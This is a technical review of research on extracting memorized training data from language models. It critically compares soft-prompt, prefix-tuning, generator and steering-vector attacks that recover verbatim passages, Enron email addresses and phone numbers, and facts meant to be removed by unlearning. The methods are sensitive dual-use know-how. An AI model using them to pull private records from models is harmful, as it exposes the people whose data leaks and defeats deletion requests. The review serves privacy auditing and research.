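$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{t\in H}\log p_t$$

where $H$ contains the $N$ tokens that currently have the lowest probabilities. With 50 tokens, $N=5$ and $\alpha=1$, each of the five hardest tokens counts eleven times as much as any other.

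After training, the attacker samples 100 suffixes for each prefix and has to choose one. If candidate $i$ came up $r_i$ times and has probability $P_i$, its confidence score is

$$C_i = \frac{r_i P_i}{\sum_j r_j P_j}$$

Suppose one candidate suffix has a probability of 10 percent and came up 80 times, and another has a probability of 15 percent and came up 20 times. The second is more probable, but the first has the higher score, 0.73. The less probable suffix can come up more often because top-p sampling favours suffixes without low-probability tokens.

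An attacker who cannot check the answers can also use the scores to rank them across prefixes. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the predictions by confidence and stopped at 100 errors, they had recovered 53.8 percent of the test suffixes, up from 47.5 percent without the new score. But high confidence is not evidence of memorization, because the score only compares candidates with one another, and a stock phrase that any model would continue the same way also scores close to 1.

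For GPT-Neo 1.3B, sampling 100 suffixes without a soft prompt and choosing the most probable one recovered 51.3 percent. A soft prompt trained with the ordinary loss raised this to 60.8 percent. Adding the smoothing term raised it to 62.3 percent, and adding the confidence score raised it to 62.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a soft prompt, and the two new ideas together add two points.

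With the soft prompt, the correct suffix was among the 100 samples for 69 percent of the prefixes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had reached 67 percent with 100 ordinary continuations and no learned vector. The test passages and sampling settings differ, and a soft prompt makes the samples less varied. When the final answer was correct, it appeared in an average of 85 of the 100 samples. Still, the two figures suggest that the soft prompt mostly makes the correct suffix come out first and adds few suffixes the model could not already generate.

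### Prefix tuning and a control on other models

*Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence among these studies that the text comes from the target model. The experimenters used the Enron collection, a part of the Pile with over 500,000 emails from about 150 users at an energy company. They gave the model some of an email's fields (date, sender, recipient and content), along with labels and learned vectors, and counted a success if its greedy output contained the missing field. They left out cases in which the input already contained the answer.

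Prefix tuning, which trains keys and values for every layer, recovered 9.04 percent of the missing fields. This was about two percentage points more than prompt tuning or p-tuning, which uses a small trained network to produce the input vectors. The figure is evidently for the largest model, with six billion parameters, because the smaller ones stayed at about 2 percent or below. Prefix tuning's control over every layer is a likelier reason for its lead than the one Zhou and colleagues suspect, which is that its vectors come at the start of the input, because prompt tuning's vectors do too. A two-point lead on one dataset is weak evidence for either explanation, especially since the best number of vectors differed between the methods. Prefix tuning did best with only five to ten, whereas Ozdayi and colleagues had seen gains with up to about 100.

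The experimenters then repeated the training on two models of similar size, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B. OPT's developers used part of the Pile but not the Enron emails, and LLaMA's developers do not mention using them. Neither model scored above 0.4 percent. The learned vectors had the same chance to pick up Enron names and formats in every model, so they cannot have supplied most of the answers. The models differ in other ways too, but a gap this large is hard to explain without memorization.

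In a second control, the experimenters shuffled the target fields among emails and trained the vectors on these false records. The six-billion-parameter model still recovered up to 5.7 percent of the real fields. False records can teach a vector the format of the task but not who sent which email, so the model must have stored that information. Accuracy was again much higher for data repeated often in training, reaching 61.2 percent for combinations of fields that occurred more than 200 times.

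### A new soft prompt for every prefix

A fixed soft prompt can adapt the model to a kind of text but not to a particular passage. In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the generator, to produce a different soft prompt for each prefix. The frozen model receives these vectors followed by the prefix and has to produce the suffix. Training backpropagates the suffix-only loss through the frozen model but updates only the generator.

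With random starting weights, the method failed completely, extracting 0.0 percent from all three GPT-Neo models. The generator's output was too unlike the embeddings that the frozen model normally receives. To solve this, Wang and colleagues copied the target model's embeddings into the generator and set up its layers so that they initially change nothing. Each layer, or block, computes

$$z = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad y = z + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(z))$$

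where LN rescales a vector, Attn is attention and FFN is the feed-forward network. Both Attn and FFN end by multiplying their result by a matrix. If that matrix is all zeros, both additions vanish and $y = x$.

Starting from zero does not prevent learning. Write one of the additions as $Wa$, where $a$ is the vector that reaches the final matrix $W$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is

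$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (Wa)}\, a^{\top}$$

which does not depend on $W$ being non-zero. The first update changes $W$, and from then on gradients also reach the weights before it.

With 50 vectors and a 50-token prefix, training therefore starts from an input that contains the prefix twice. Wang and colleagues tested that input as a baseline, and it cut GPT-Neo 1.3B's extraction rate from 46.0 to 10.0 percent, probably because the model continues the repetition and goes back to the beginning of the prefix. The generator starts with a bad prompt, but the prompt is made of ordinary token embeddings that training can improve.

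The trained generator raised exact extraction rates to 42.1 percent for GPT-Neo 125M, 65.1 percent for the 1.3B model and 70.2 percent for the 2.7B model. Fixed soft prompts reached 23.9, 53.2 and 64.1 percent in the same experiments. The generator also did best on all four Pythia models, with rates from 51.3 to 70.2 percent, and on StarCoderBase, a family of models for program code, with 8.2 to 11.0 percent. (The abstract gives the largest relative gain as 112.75 percent, but the rates for GPT-Neo 125M work out at 122.75 percent.)

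Ozdayi and colleagues had not checked whether a soft prompt helps merely by moving the passage away from the start of the input. Wang and colleagues tested this with another baseline, putting the first 50 tokens of the vocabulary in front of each prefix, and the rate for GPT-Neo 1.3B fell to 39.2 percent. Other tokens might lower the rate less, but the gain does not seem to come from the change of position.

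### Whether the generator adds its own memory

A fixed soft prompt of 50 vectors for GPT-Neo 1.3B contains 102,400 numbers. A single standard transformer block of the same width contains about 50 million, nearly 500 times as many. If the generator trains on 14,000 passages and a new 50-token suffix takes about 150 bits to encode, all the training suffixes take 2.1 million bits. The generator has more than 20 trained numbers per bit, so it may well have room to store them all. The 50 vectors it produces for each prefix could also easily carry one suffix to the frozen model.

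Stored suffixes would help on the test passages only where those passages share wording with the ones used to train the generator. But a generator could store far more stock notices than the few dozen that fit in a fixed soft prompt, and use the prefix to select the right one. It could also act as a small language model, predicting the suffix from the prefix and passing hints to the target model.

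Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra parameters alone explain the gain by giving the generator the same input for every passage. GPT-Neo 2.7B's rate fell from 70.2 to 63.0 percent, about the same as with an ordinary soft prompt. They correctly conclude that the advantage comes from adapting to the prefix, but the test doesn't show whether the text was stored in GPT-Neo or in the generator. A generator that had stored suffixes would also need the prefix to select the right one, so it would lose its advantage too if its input were always the same.

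The generator added 23 points for the smallest GPT-Neo and 16 for the largest. This difference may arise because the generator compensates for a weaker target model, or because plain prompting left fewer passages to recover from the largest one. For all seven GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the generator recovered between 29 and 36 percent of the passages that plain prompting had missed.

The StarCoderBase results are more informative because those passages were sampled at random from the training code, not selected for being easy to extract. On them, the generator added only about two points and lowered the average loss on test suffixes by about 4 percent, compared with 44 percent for GPT-Neo 1.3B on the benchmark. If the generator had simply become a good general predictor, the loss on code should have fallen further. Its large gains seem to depend on something particular to the benchmark's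 heavily copied passages. The two main possibilities are that the target model had memorized them or that their wording appears on both sides of the train-test split.

The generator could therefore be supplying the suffix itself, like the "repeat after me" prompts of Cooper and colleagues. None of the experiments ran the generator on matched text that the target model was not trained on.

Zhou and colleagues' false records suggest another test. A researcher could train the generator only on text that was not in the target model's training data, remove any copies of benchmark wording, and then run it on the benchmark. If most of the 19-point gain for GPT-Neo 1.3B remained, the text would have to come from the target model. If the gain disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the generator might need memorized examples to learn how to elicit memorized text.

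Another approach restricts the vectors instead of enlarging them. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* looks for soft prompts with few non-zero entries that still produce a target string, as a substitute that requires less computation than the search used to calculate the compression ratio. The paper reports that this measure separates memorized from non-memorized text. It applies to strings that the tester already has, so it is a measurement rather than an attack.

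### Combined losses and a decoding rule

CoSPED, which Yang and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, again uses one soft prompt for all prefixes but changes the loss. Its best version replaces the ordinary loss with focal loss, an existing method that multiplies each token's term by $(1-p_t)^2$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token with a probability of 90 percent gets a weight of 0.01, and one with 20 percent gets 0.64. This version also includes the smoothing term from *Ethicist* and a new "additive" term for tokens that the model often got wrong during training, most of which are common words. Yang and colleagues also tried a smoothing term that covers more tokens when the loss is high, and a term for the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary.

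| Training loss, GPT-Neo 1.3B | Exact extraction rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 61.2% |
| Ordinary loss and smoothing | 62.7% |
| Focal loss and smoothing | 63.3% |
| Focal loss, smoothing and the additive term | 64.9% |

All the changes to the loss together add 3.7 points, or 37 of the 1,000 test passages, and the smoothing term from 2023 accounts for 1.5 of those points. Some of this gain may be luck, since the top score of 64.9 percent is the best of 17 combinations and the paper mentions no separate set of passages for choosing between them. Adding more terms did not always help, and focal loss with two of the new terms scored 61.2 percent, no better than the ordinary loss.

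The headline rate of 65.2 percent is only 0.3 points higher, and the difference presumably comes from the decoding rule. The rule generates several suffixes, takes them in groups of three, and chooses the one whose share of distinct tokens is closest to 70 percent (35 tokens in a 50-token suffix). Yang and colleagues call this "self consistency", but the formula does not measure whether the candidates agree. It favours text with a normal amount of repetition, whether or not the model memorized it. In their comparison of decoding methods, the rule reached 64.2 percent, against 64.5 percent for beam search, and was faster.

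That comparison is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues say it uses the ordinary loss, but its rates for greedy decoding (58.7 percent) and beam search (64.5 percent) are the same as those reported in *Ethicist*, which used the smoothing loss. They also credit *Ethicist* with 62.3 percent, its rate without the confidence score. CoSPED's rate is 0.7 points higher than the best in *Ethicist*, which came from beam search.

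On Pythia 1.4B, CoSPED reached 51.7 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Pythia's architecture, which they think makes the model harder to manipulate with a soft prompt. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark's organisers used GPT-Neo 1.3B to choose the passages. With 150 tokens of prefix, CoSPED recovered 95.1 percent of them from GPT-Neo but only 65.0 percent from Pythia, which may never have memorized many of the rest.

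The trained vectors do not carry over to another model. Yang and colleagues replaced each of the 100 vectors trained for GPT-Neo 1.3B with the nearest real token. When they tried these tokens on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the extraction rate fell from 59.0 to 38.4 percent. The nearest tokens were the first 100 entries of the vocabulary, in order, which suggests that training started from those embeddings and moved them only slightly. If so, small shifts that no typed token can express turned a prompt that reduces extraction into one that increases it.

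### Which rates can be compared

The rates in the table are for exact 50-token suffixes, except the email rates. The "plain" column gives the rate without learned vectors under the same decoding method, if the study measured it.

| Attack | Model | Passages | Prefix tokens | Decoding | Plain | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Benchmark, 14,000 training, 1,000 test | 50 | Greedy | 45.0% | 54.3% |
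| *Ethicist* | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Benchmark, 12,600 training, 1,000 test | 50 | Greedy | – | 58.7% |
| | | | 50 | 100 top-p samples | 51.3% | 62.8% |
| | | | 50 | Beam search | – | 64.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Benchmark, 15,000 in all | 50 | Probably greedy | 18.9% | 42.1% |
| | GPT-Neo 1.3B | | 50 | | 46.0% | 65.1% |
| | GPT-Neo 2.7B | | 50 | | 54.0% | 70.2% |
| | Pythia 410M | | 50 | | 23.6% | 51.3% |
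| | Pythia 1.4B | | 50 | | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| | Pythia 2.8B | | 50 | | 51.7% | 66.9% |
| | Pythia 6.9B | | 50 | | 56.1% | 70.2% |
| | StarCoderBase 1B | Random code, 40,000 in all | 50 | Probably greedy | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| | StarCoderBase 3B | | 50 | | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| | StarCoderBase 7B | | 50 | | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Benchmark, 15,000 in all | 50 | Distinct-token rule | – | 65.2% |
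| | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Benchmark, 16,000 in all | 150 | – | – | 95.1% |
| | Pythia 1.4B | Benchmark, 16,000 in all | 50 | – | – | 51.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six-billion-parameter model | Enron emails | Labelled fields | Greedy | – | 9.04% of fields |

The safest comparison is between the last two columns of a single row. Across studies, only the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B with 50-token prefixes are reasonably comparable, though they use different random splits. A rate of 65 percent on 1,000 passages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between 64.5, 65.1 and 65.2 percent could easily be due to chance.

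The decoding method matters more. With greedy decoding, the rates are 54.3 percent for the original soft prompt, 58.7 percent for *Ethicist* and 65.1 percent for the generator, assuming that Wang and colleagues decoded greedily. They probably did, because their rate without a soft prompt, 46.0 percent, is close to other greedy results for the same model. The generator would then need only one output per prefix to match what the other attacks achieve by comparing many candidates. It is probably the strongest of these attacks, but also the one whose success is the weakest evidence of what the target model itself has memorized.

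### Newer and larger models

GPT-Neo was released in 2021, and Pythia and StarCoderBase in 2023. The models in the table have at most about seven billion parameters. No published study appears to have measured verbatim extraction with a soft prompt on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested plain prompting on OLMo 3, an open model from late 2025, by giving it the openings of 1,000 training passages and sampling ten continuations of each. The true next 50 tokens appeared in 0.2 percent of continuations for passages that occur once in the training data, 0.9 percent for those that occur two to nine times, and 2.8 percent for those that occur ten times or more. These rates are far below the 45 percent for GPT-Neo 1.3B, but the OLMo 3 passages were not selected for the model's ability to complete them.

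Other attacks can extract a good deal of training text from larger models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model highly uncertain, and therefore more likely to output training text. Without using any training data, the attack reached verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2 percent on Llama 2 70B. The figure for Llama 3 70B Instruct was 18.8 percent, but that model was not frozen, since it had additional training on prompts paired with irrelevant answers. The attack does not try to complete a given passage, so its rates cannot be compared with those in the table.

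It is therefore unknown how much a learned vector would add on a current model. OLMo 3 would be a good model to test this on, because its training data is public.

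## Personal data: a soft prompt and a steering direction that raise leakage

In the Enron emails, an email address takes about ten tokens and a phone number about six, so a model can leak either without reproducing a whole passage. An attacker may want one particular person's number, or as many real numbers as possible from anyone. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *ProPILE*, trained a soft prompt for the first task. Marchyok and colleagues trained steering vectors for the second, in a method called UniLeak. The difference matters for privacy because a phone number may do little harm in an unrelated context but identifies a person when it appears next to their name.

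### A soft prompt trained on 128 records

Kim and colleagues attacked OPT-1.3B, an open model whose training data included part of the Pile. They searched the Pile for documents that contain a name, phone number, email address and postal address together, and set aside 10,000 such records for testing. The automatic search made some errors, including records that belong to businesses. They placed a soft prompt of 20 vectors before a sentence with the person's other details, and trained the prompt on 128 further records to make the phone number as probable as possible.

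With the soft prompt, greedy decoding gave the correct phone number for 1.3 percent of the 10,000 test records, or about 130 (elsewhere the paper gives this result as 1.5 percent). The baseline is less clear because Kim and colleagues report two different figures. One is 0.0047 percent for five hand-written prompts, which would be less than one record in 10,000. The other, in a separate table, is five exact matches for a single hand-written prompt, or 0.05 percent if it covers the same records. By the second count, the soft prompt produced about 26 times as many correct answers.

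The experiment has no control group of people outside the training data, but one is hardly necessary for phone numbers. A postal address may reveal the area code, which leaves seven digits. Guessing those at random for all 10,000 records would give an expected 0.001 correct answers. The soft prompt was large enough to store the 128 numbers it was trained on, at about 33 bits each, but it wasn't trained on the test records. It could still have stored a test number if a training record had the same one, such as an office switchboard number, and Kim and colleagues don't mention checking for this. Unless many numbers were shared, most of the 130 numbers must have come from the model's weights.

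The true rate for memorized records could be higher, since OPT's developers used only part of the Pile, so some of the test records may not have been in the training data. It could also be a little lower, because Kim and colleagues trained for 700 passes, kept the version with the most exact matches, and didn't say which records they used to choose it.

Training on 16 records gave 0.12 percent, and longer soft prompts leaked more. Soft prompts that started from the embedding of the word "phone" increased leakage, but those that started from random vectors or the average of all embeddings did not. *PII-Scope* (2024), a later benchmark of attacks on personal data, also found that soft prompt results depend on the starting vectors and the length of training. A soft prompt's failure to extract personal data is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

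Kim and colleagues also replaced the trained vectors with the nearest real tokens and typed these in front of the prompt. The average probability of the correct number in OPT-1.3B was 57 times higher than with the hand-written prompt alone, but exact matches fell from five to three. The new average, $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$, is still about one success in 290,000 attempts, so a large relative increase in probability can leave almost everyone's number as hard to extract as before.

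### Steering vectors trained on the model's own text

UniLeak starts from 200,000 texts of the model's own, in which software has marked anything that looks like an email address, phone number or name. For each of the three types of data, Marchyok and colleagues trained one vector per layer, all layers together. If $l_i$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, the loss for a text is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}; v)$$

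Only the marked tokens contribute to training. When the researchers included all tokens, the number of real names they extracted from GPT-Neo fell from 4,253 to 3,862, perhaps because the vectors then also learned the particular texts around the names. The labels do not distinguish real records from invented ones, so an invented email address contributes to training just as a real one does.

The three target models were GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, Phi-2 with 2.7 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Marchyok and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further) on part of the Enron emails or of TREC, a collection of mailing-list messages from the World Wide Web Consortium, and then froze them. *PII-Scope* found much higher extraction rates in fine-tuned models than in models without fine-tuning. UniLeak's totals therefore apply to models that have recently trained on thousands of private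 emails, and are weak evidence of how much the same models leak as released.

### Why not an average, and why only the first token

Personal data appears too rarely in ordinary output for the usual averaging method. Marchyok and colleagues also had no clear examples of the opposite behaviour, because a text that contains no email address so far may include one in the next sentence.

They tried a version of the method on 400 items from a model's own output. For each item, they found the contexts in which the model was most and least confident of producing it. They subtracted the hidden state in the low-confidence context from the one in the high-confidence context, then added the difference just before the item in the low-confidence context. The probability of most items barely changed, and it fell for nearly half of them.

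This is weaker evidence against averaging than the paper suggests, because the researchers tested 400 separate differences rather than their average, and averaging might have removed some of the noise. *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of the same researchers, did use averages. It compared the 100 single-token prompts that drew the most personal data from a model with the 100 that drew the least, and computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. The researchers used this difference to analyse why some prompts work, but did not add it to a model, so whether it would increase leakage is an open question.

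UniLeak adds its vectors only at the first token. The target models have no fixed markers for the start of a user's message or a reply, so the only choices that suit every input are the first position and all positions. Marchyok and colleagues compared the two on GPT-Neo. The loss on held-out generated text fell steadily from 4.0 to 1.9 with the vectors at the first position. When they were added at every position, the loss rose as high as 20 and never fell below 10, and the steered model produced incoherent text, often repeating a single token.

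This is probably because personal data takes up only a small share of any text, so steering toward email addresses at every position helps at a few positions and hurts at the rest. A change at the first position can have different effects at different points in the text, as it did in GPT-2. Subramani and colleagues could also steer GPT-2 at every position because they fitted each vector to one known sentence, but a UniLeak vector has to work for all kinds of text.

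In Phi-2, adding a single vector at the first layer extracted about as many email addresses as adding vectors at all layers, while adding vectors at the next few layers extracted far fewer. Adding a vector to the first token at the first layer amounts to giving that token a new embedding, so this version of UniLeak is close to a soft prompt of length one. Marchyok and colleagues also found that a permanent change to a model's embeddings can raise leakage, though not consistently.

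### Results by model

Marchyok and colleagues applied steering to two existing attacks that extract personal data from a model. The simpler attack gives the model only a start marker and samples each next token from the 40 most probable. The stronger one, by Keum and colleagues, uses about 20 single-token prompts chosen because they extracted a lot of personal data from another model. Each attack produced 200,000 texts. Marchyok's team counted the distinct items of each type of personal data that also occurred in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the totals with and without steering.

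| Model and data | Prompts | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, TREC | Start marker | 716 → 729 | 135 → 133 | 4,017 → 4,293 |
| | Optimized | 741 → 749 | 137 → 140 | 4,399 → 4,193 |
| GPT-Neo, Enron | Start marker | 2,428 → 2,442 | 1,957 → 2,045 | 21,651 → 21,767 |
| | Optimized | 2,363 → 2,152 | 2,040 → 2,014 | 21,884 → 22,355 |
| Phi-2, TREC | Start marker | 835 → 846 | 143 → 144 | 4,345 → 4,447 |
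| | Optimized | 887 → 904 | 153 → 156 | 4,400 → 4,161 |
| Phi-2, Enron | Start marker | 4,841 → 6,542 | 2,299 → 3,506 | 28,431 → 35,741 |
| | Optimized | 6,666 → 6,817 | 2,849 → 3,953 | 28,664 → 34,466 |
| Llama 3 8B, TREC | Start marker | 975 → 1,412 | 264 → 396 | 2,019 → 5,905 |
| | Optimized | 3,840 → 273 | 901 → 981 | 8,071 → 7,419 |
| Llama 3 8B, Enron | Start marker | 7,944 → 4,472 | 3,330 → 1,709 | 27,227 → 33,857 |
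| | Optimized | 11,140 → 12,186 | 4,078 → 4,766 | 38,411 → 51,810 |

Steering raised the total in 27 of 36 comparisons, but the median change was only about 2 percent. The most consistent gains came from Phi-2 on Enron, where all six totals rose, by up to 52 percent. Llama 3 had both the largest gains and the largest losses. Steering added 13,399 names with optimized prompts on Enron, but it cut the number of email addresses from 3,840 to 273 with the same kind of prompts on TREC. Marchyok and colleagues don't explain the drop.

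Steering changed no total for GPT-Neo by more than 9 percent, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the totals vary by chance. Keum and colleagues had used the same optimized prompts without steering on their own fine-tuned copy of GPT-Neo and extracted 2,513 email addresses from Enron, compared with 2,363 for the unsteered attack here. That 6 percent difference is larger than most of the effects of steering on this model.

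The comparison also leaves out the 200,000 texts needed to train the vectors. An attacker without steering could use that effort to generate more text. When Keum and colleagues did this with GPT-Neo on Enron, they found about 2,500 email addresses in 200,000 texts and about 4,000 in a million. By rough interpolation, doubling the number of texts would yield 20 to 25 percent more addresses. All of the steering gains for GPT-Neo are smaller than that, but four of the six for Phi-2 on Enron are larger. An attacker also has to train the vectors only once and can then use them for any number of texts. The vectors work even with prompts they were not trained on. On GPT-Neo and TREC, the optimized prompts extracted 768 email addresses with vectors trained on start-marker text, and 749 with vectors trained on text from the same prompts.

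### How far the extracted sets overlap

A new attack can be useful for an audit even if it finds no more records in total, as long as it finds some that other attacks miss. For phone numbers from Phi-2 on Enron, between 1 and 13 percent of the records were unique to each attack. For email addresses, the optimized prompts with steering found 1,457 that every other attack missed, about a fifth of all the addresses that method found.

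Some of this difference would appear without steering, because the attacks sample at random and two runs of the same attack return different records. The paper does not compare such runs. Keum and colleagues provide a partial substitute for that comparison. They chose one set of optimized prompts using an ordinary model and another using a fine-tuned model, then tried both sets on GPT-Neo with Enron. The two sets found 1,884 email addresses in common, while 629 came only from the first and 587 only from the second, so changing the prompts altered about a quarter of each set's results. Marchyok and colleagues did find that steered attacks overlapped less with the unsteered ones than the unsteered ones did with each other, which suggests that steering adds some variety of its own.

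### What changes inside the model

Marchyok and colleagues used the logit lens to see at which layers the vectors change the model's predictions. The logit lens applies the model's output head to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. They gave Phi-2, fine-tuned on TREC, 10,000 prompts that it normally continues with a name. With or without steering, the first token of the name had almost no probability until around layer 20 of 32. After that, steering raised the token's probability slightly. The vectors therefore seem to strengthen a prediction that the model was already forming.

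A second analysis divided the final score of the name token among the attention and feed-forward steps of the last ten layers. Most contributions hardly changed, but one attention step near the end, which had not been the largest contributor before, contributed substantially more. Both analyses cover a case in which steering had little effect on the totals. Steering this model added 102 names with the start marker and lost 239 with the optimized prompts. Nobody has done the same analyses for Phi-2 on Enron, where steering had a larger effect.

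For items that only a single method had found, the researchers also compared the model's last hidden state before it produced the item with its state at the corresponding place in the training emails. In Phi-2, the states were 1 to 54 percent more similar with steering than without it for email addresses and phone numbers. For names, the similarity with and without steering differed by 1 to 10 percent. In GPT-Neo, the increase was 1 to 6 percent. Steering evidently brings the model closer to its state just before an address in a real email. It could do so by making the model recall a particular email or write more convincing emails in general.

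### More personal-looking output or more true records

The training objective rewards anything that looks like personal data, so one would expect steering to produce more of it, true and false. The number of true records could then rise without the model drawing any more reliably on its memory. To tell these effects apart, one needs the precision of the output, which *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) defines in essence as

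$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{distinct items found in both the output and the training data}}{\text{distinct items found in the output}}$$

Marchyok and colleagues report only the number of real email addresses a model produces, not the share of the addresses it produces that are real. Suppose a model produces 10,000 distinct addresses and 20 percent of them, or 2,000, are real. If steering doubles the output to 20,000 and the share that are real falls to 15 percent, the model leaks 3,000 real addresses. An attacker who can't check the addresses would then have 1,000 more real ones, but also 17,000 false ones instead of 8,000.

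Low precision is common in models that have not been fine-tuned on emails. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Neo 1.3B with 5,000 prompts, such as a request to send an email to some address. On average, the model wrote 1,632 distinct email-like strings, of which 27 appeared in the Enron part of its training data. For phone numbers, 15 of 939 did. The researchers checked only Enron, so real details from other parts of the Pile count as false. Even so, counting every personal-looking string as a leak would have overstated the known leakage about sixty-fold.

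In the same study, precision and the number of real addresses sometimes rose together. When the prompt was a blank email header, 0.3 percent of the addresses from the smallest Pythia model were real, compared with 4.1 percent for Pythia 1.4B and 7.5 percent for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. GPT-Neo 1.3B produced 172 real addresses after blank headers, more than six times as many as after the requests, and this prompting required no access to the model's internals. Steering might also raise both quantities, but we can't tell without the total number of addresses generated.

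An experiment by Marchyok and colleagues suggests that the vectors do not specifically target real records. The researchers varied the share of real email addresses in the generated text used to train the vectors, keeping the amount of text fixed. More real addresses did not consistently increase extraction, which was highest when 25 percent were real. The researchers conclude that real and invented items share the features that steering exploits. If so, the vector makes the model more likely to write an email address, and the weights determine whether the address is real.

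A model can also output text that matches the training data without having memorized it. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a model can produce a real email address by combining a first name, a last name and a company's domain. Names are the easiest to match by chance. Keum and colleagues counted 163,420 distinct names in an Enron training set made with the same split, and any model trained on English text can produce many of them. The 51,810 names from Llama 3 are therefore the weakest evidence of memorization in the table, even though they are the largest total. Phone numbers are harder to guess, unless a company's numbers all begin with the same six digits. If the company used 2,000 of the 10,000 possible endings, one guess in five would be correct.

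Two findings suggest that memorization still accounts for many of the matches with email addresses and phone numbers. In Makhlouf and colleagues' study, the combined attacks recovered 0.2 percent of the addresses that occurred once in the training data and 27 percent of those that occurred 50 times or more. Keum and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning of GPT-Neo on Enron after removing duplicate text. The number of email addresses extracted by the optimized prompts fell from 2,513 to 50 and the number of phone numbers from 2,008 to 94, while the number of names fell less sharply, from 24,590 to 5,058. This second result exaggerates the role of memorization, because the model also became much worse at predicting emails in general and so probably at guessing addresses. Neither study used steering, so the additional records that UniLeak finds could include a larger share of lucky guesses.

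The fine-tuning setup would allow a matched comparison. Marchyok and colleagues trained on 45 percent of each email collection and kept the rest for validation and testing, so items that occur only in the held-out emails could serve as controls. If steering raised the number of matches with control and training items by the same proportion, the gain would come from better imitation of company emails, but if it raised only the matches with training items, the gain would come from memory. The test would need a model that had never seen the emails before fine-tuning, which rules out GPT-Neo for Enron.

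## Text recovered from models after unlearning

People whose details a model leaks, or publishers whose books it reproduces, may ask the developer to remove the data. Retraining the model without the data would do this reliably, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead make smaller changes to the existing weights. Some lower the probability of the text to be removed, called the forget set. Others train the model to give different answers. Most also try to preserve performance on the rest of the data, called the retain set.

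Developers usually check whether unlearning worked by asking the model about the material it was trained to forget, but a model can fail one question and still answer another. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model replied that there is no such character when asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts. A learned vector is a stronger test than a typed question, but it can also supply the answer itself, which would wrongly suggest that the model still knows it.

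### How a model can encode an answer without giving it

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's hidden states can contain an answer that has no effect on its output. Suppose the output head computes token scores $Wh + b$ and there is a direction $u$ for which $Wu = \lambda\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Moving the hidden state a distance $c$ along $u$ gives

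$$W(h + cu) + b = Wh + b + c\lambda\mathbf{1}$$

Adding the same amount $c$ to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If $c$ took one value when the answer was 2004 and another when it was 2005, the hidden state would encode the year but the output would not reveal it.

The proof shows only that this is possible. To test whether it happens, Reisizadeh's team used part of the forget set to train a new output head for each layer of several unlearned models, then tested the heads on the rest. One test question was what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. An unlearned Llama 2 answered 2004, but the new head at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. The model might have inferred the year without the forgotten article, though, because the couple's civil partnership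 in 2005 was widely reported.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that even a simple linear classifier could tell from an unlearned model's hidden states whether a text belonged to the forget set. This is only limited evidence that the model retained the forget set, because the classifier could succeed by recognizing a person's name if questions about that person appear in both its training and test data. That would work even in a model that had never seen the forget set.

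### Steering with anonymized questions

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, tried to recover answers from the Harry Potter model without training a vector at all. They took a question such as "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" and made several versions in which other names replaced the ones from the books. They ran the original and the anonymized versions through the unlearned model, and recorded the hidden state at the point where it was about to produce the first token of its answer. For a question $Q$ with $N$ anonymized versions $Q_n^*$, the steering vector at layer $\ell$ is

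$$d_\ell(Q) = h_\ell(Q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_\ell(Q_n^*)$$

The subtraction removes what all the versions have in common, such as the request for a friend's name, and leaves whatever the model still associates with Harry Potter. The experimenters doubled the resulting vector and added it just before the last layer, only while the model generated the first token. They then sampled 2,000 answers of up to ten tokens for each of 62 questions that the original Llama 2 could answer easily.

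Earlier researchers counted an attack as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere among many attempts. That doesn't help an attacker who can't tell which answer is right. Seyitoğlu's team scored each answer by how often its most common word appeared across the samples, ignoring words like "the". If "Ron" appears in 500 answers and "Tom" in 200, an answer containing "Ron" scores higher. The AUC here is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

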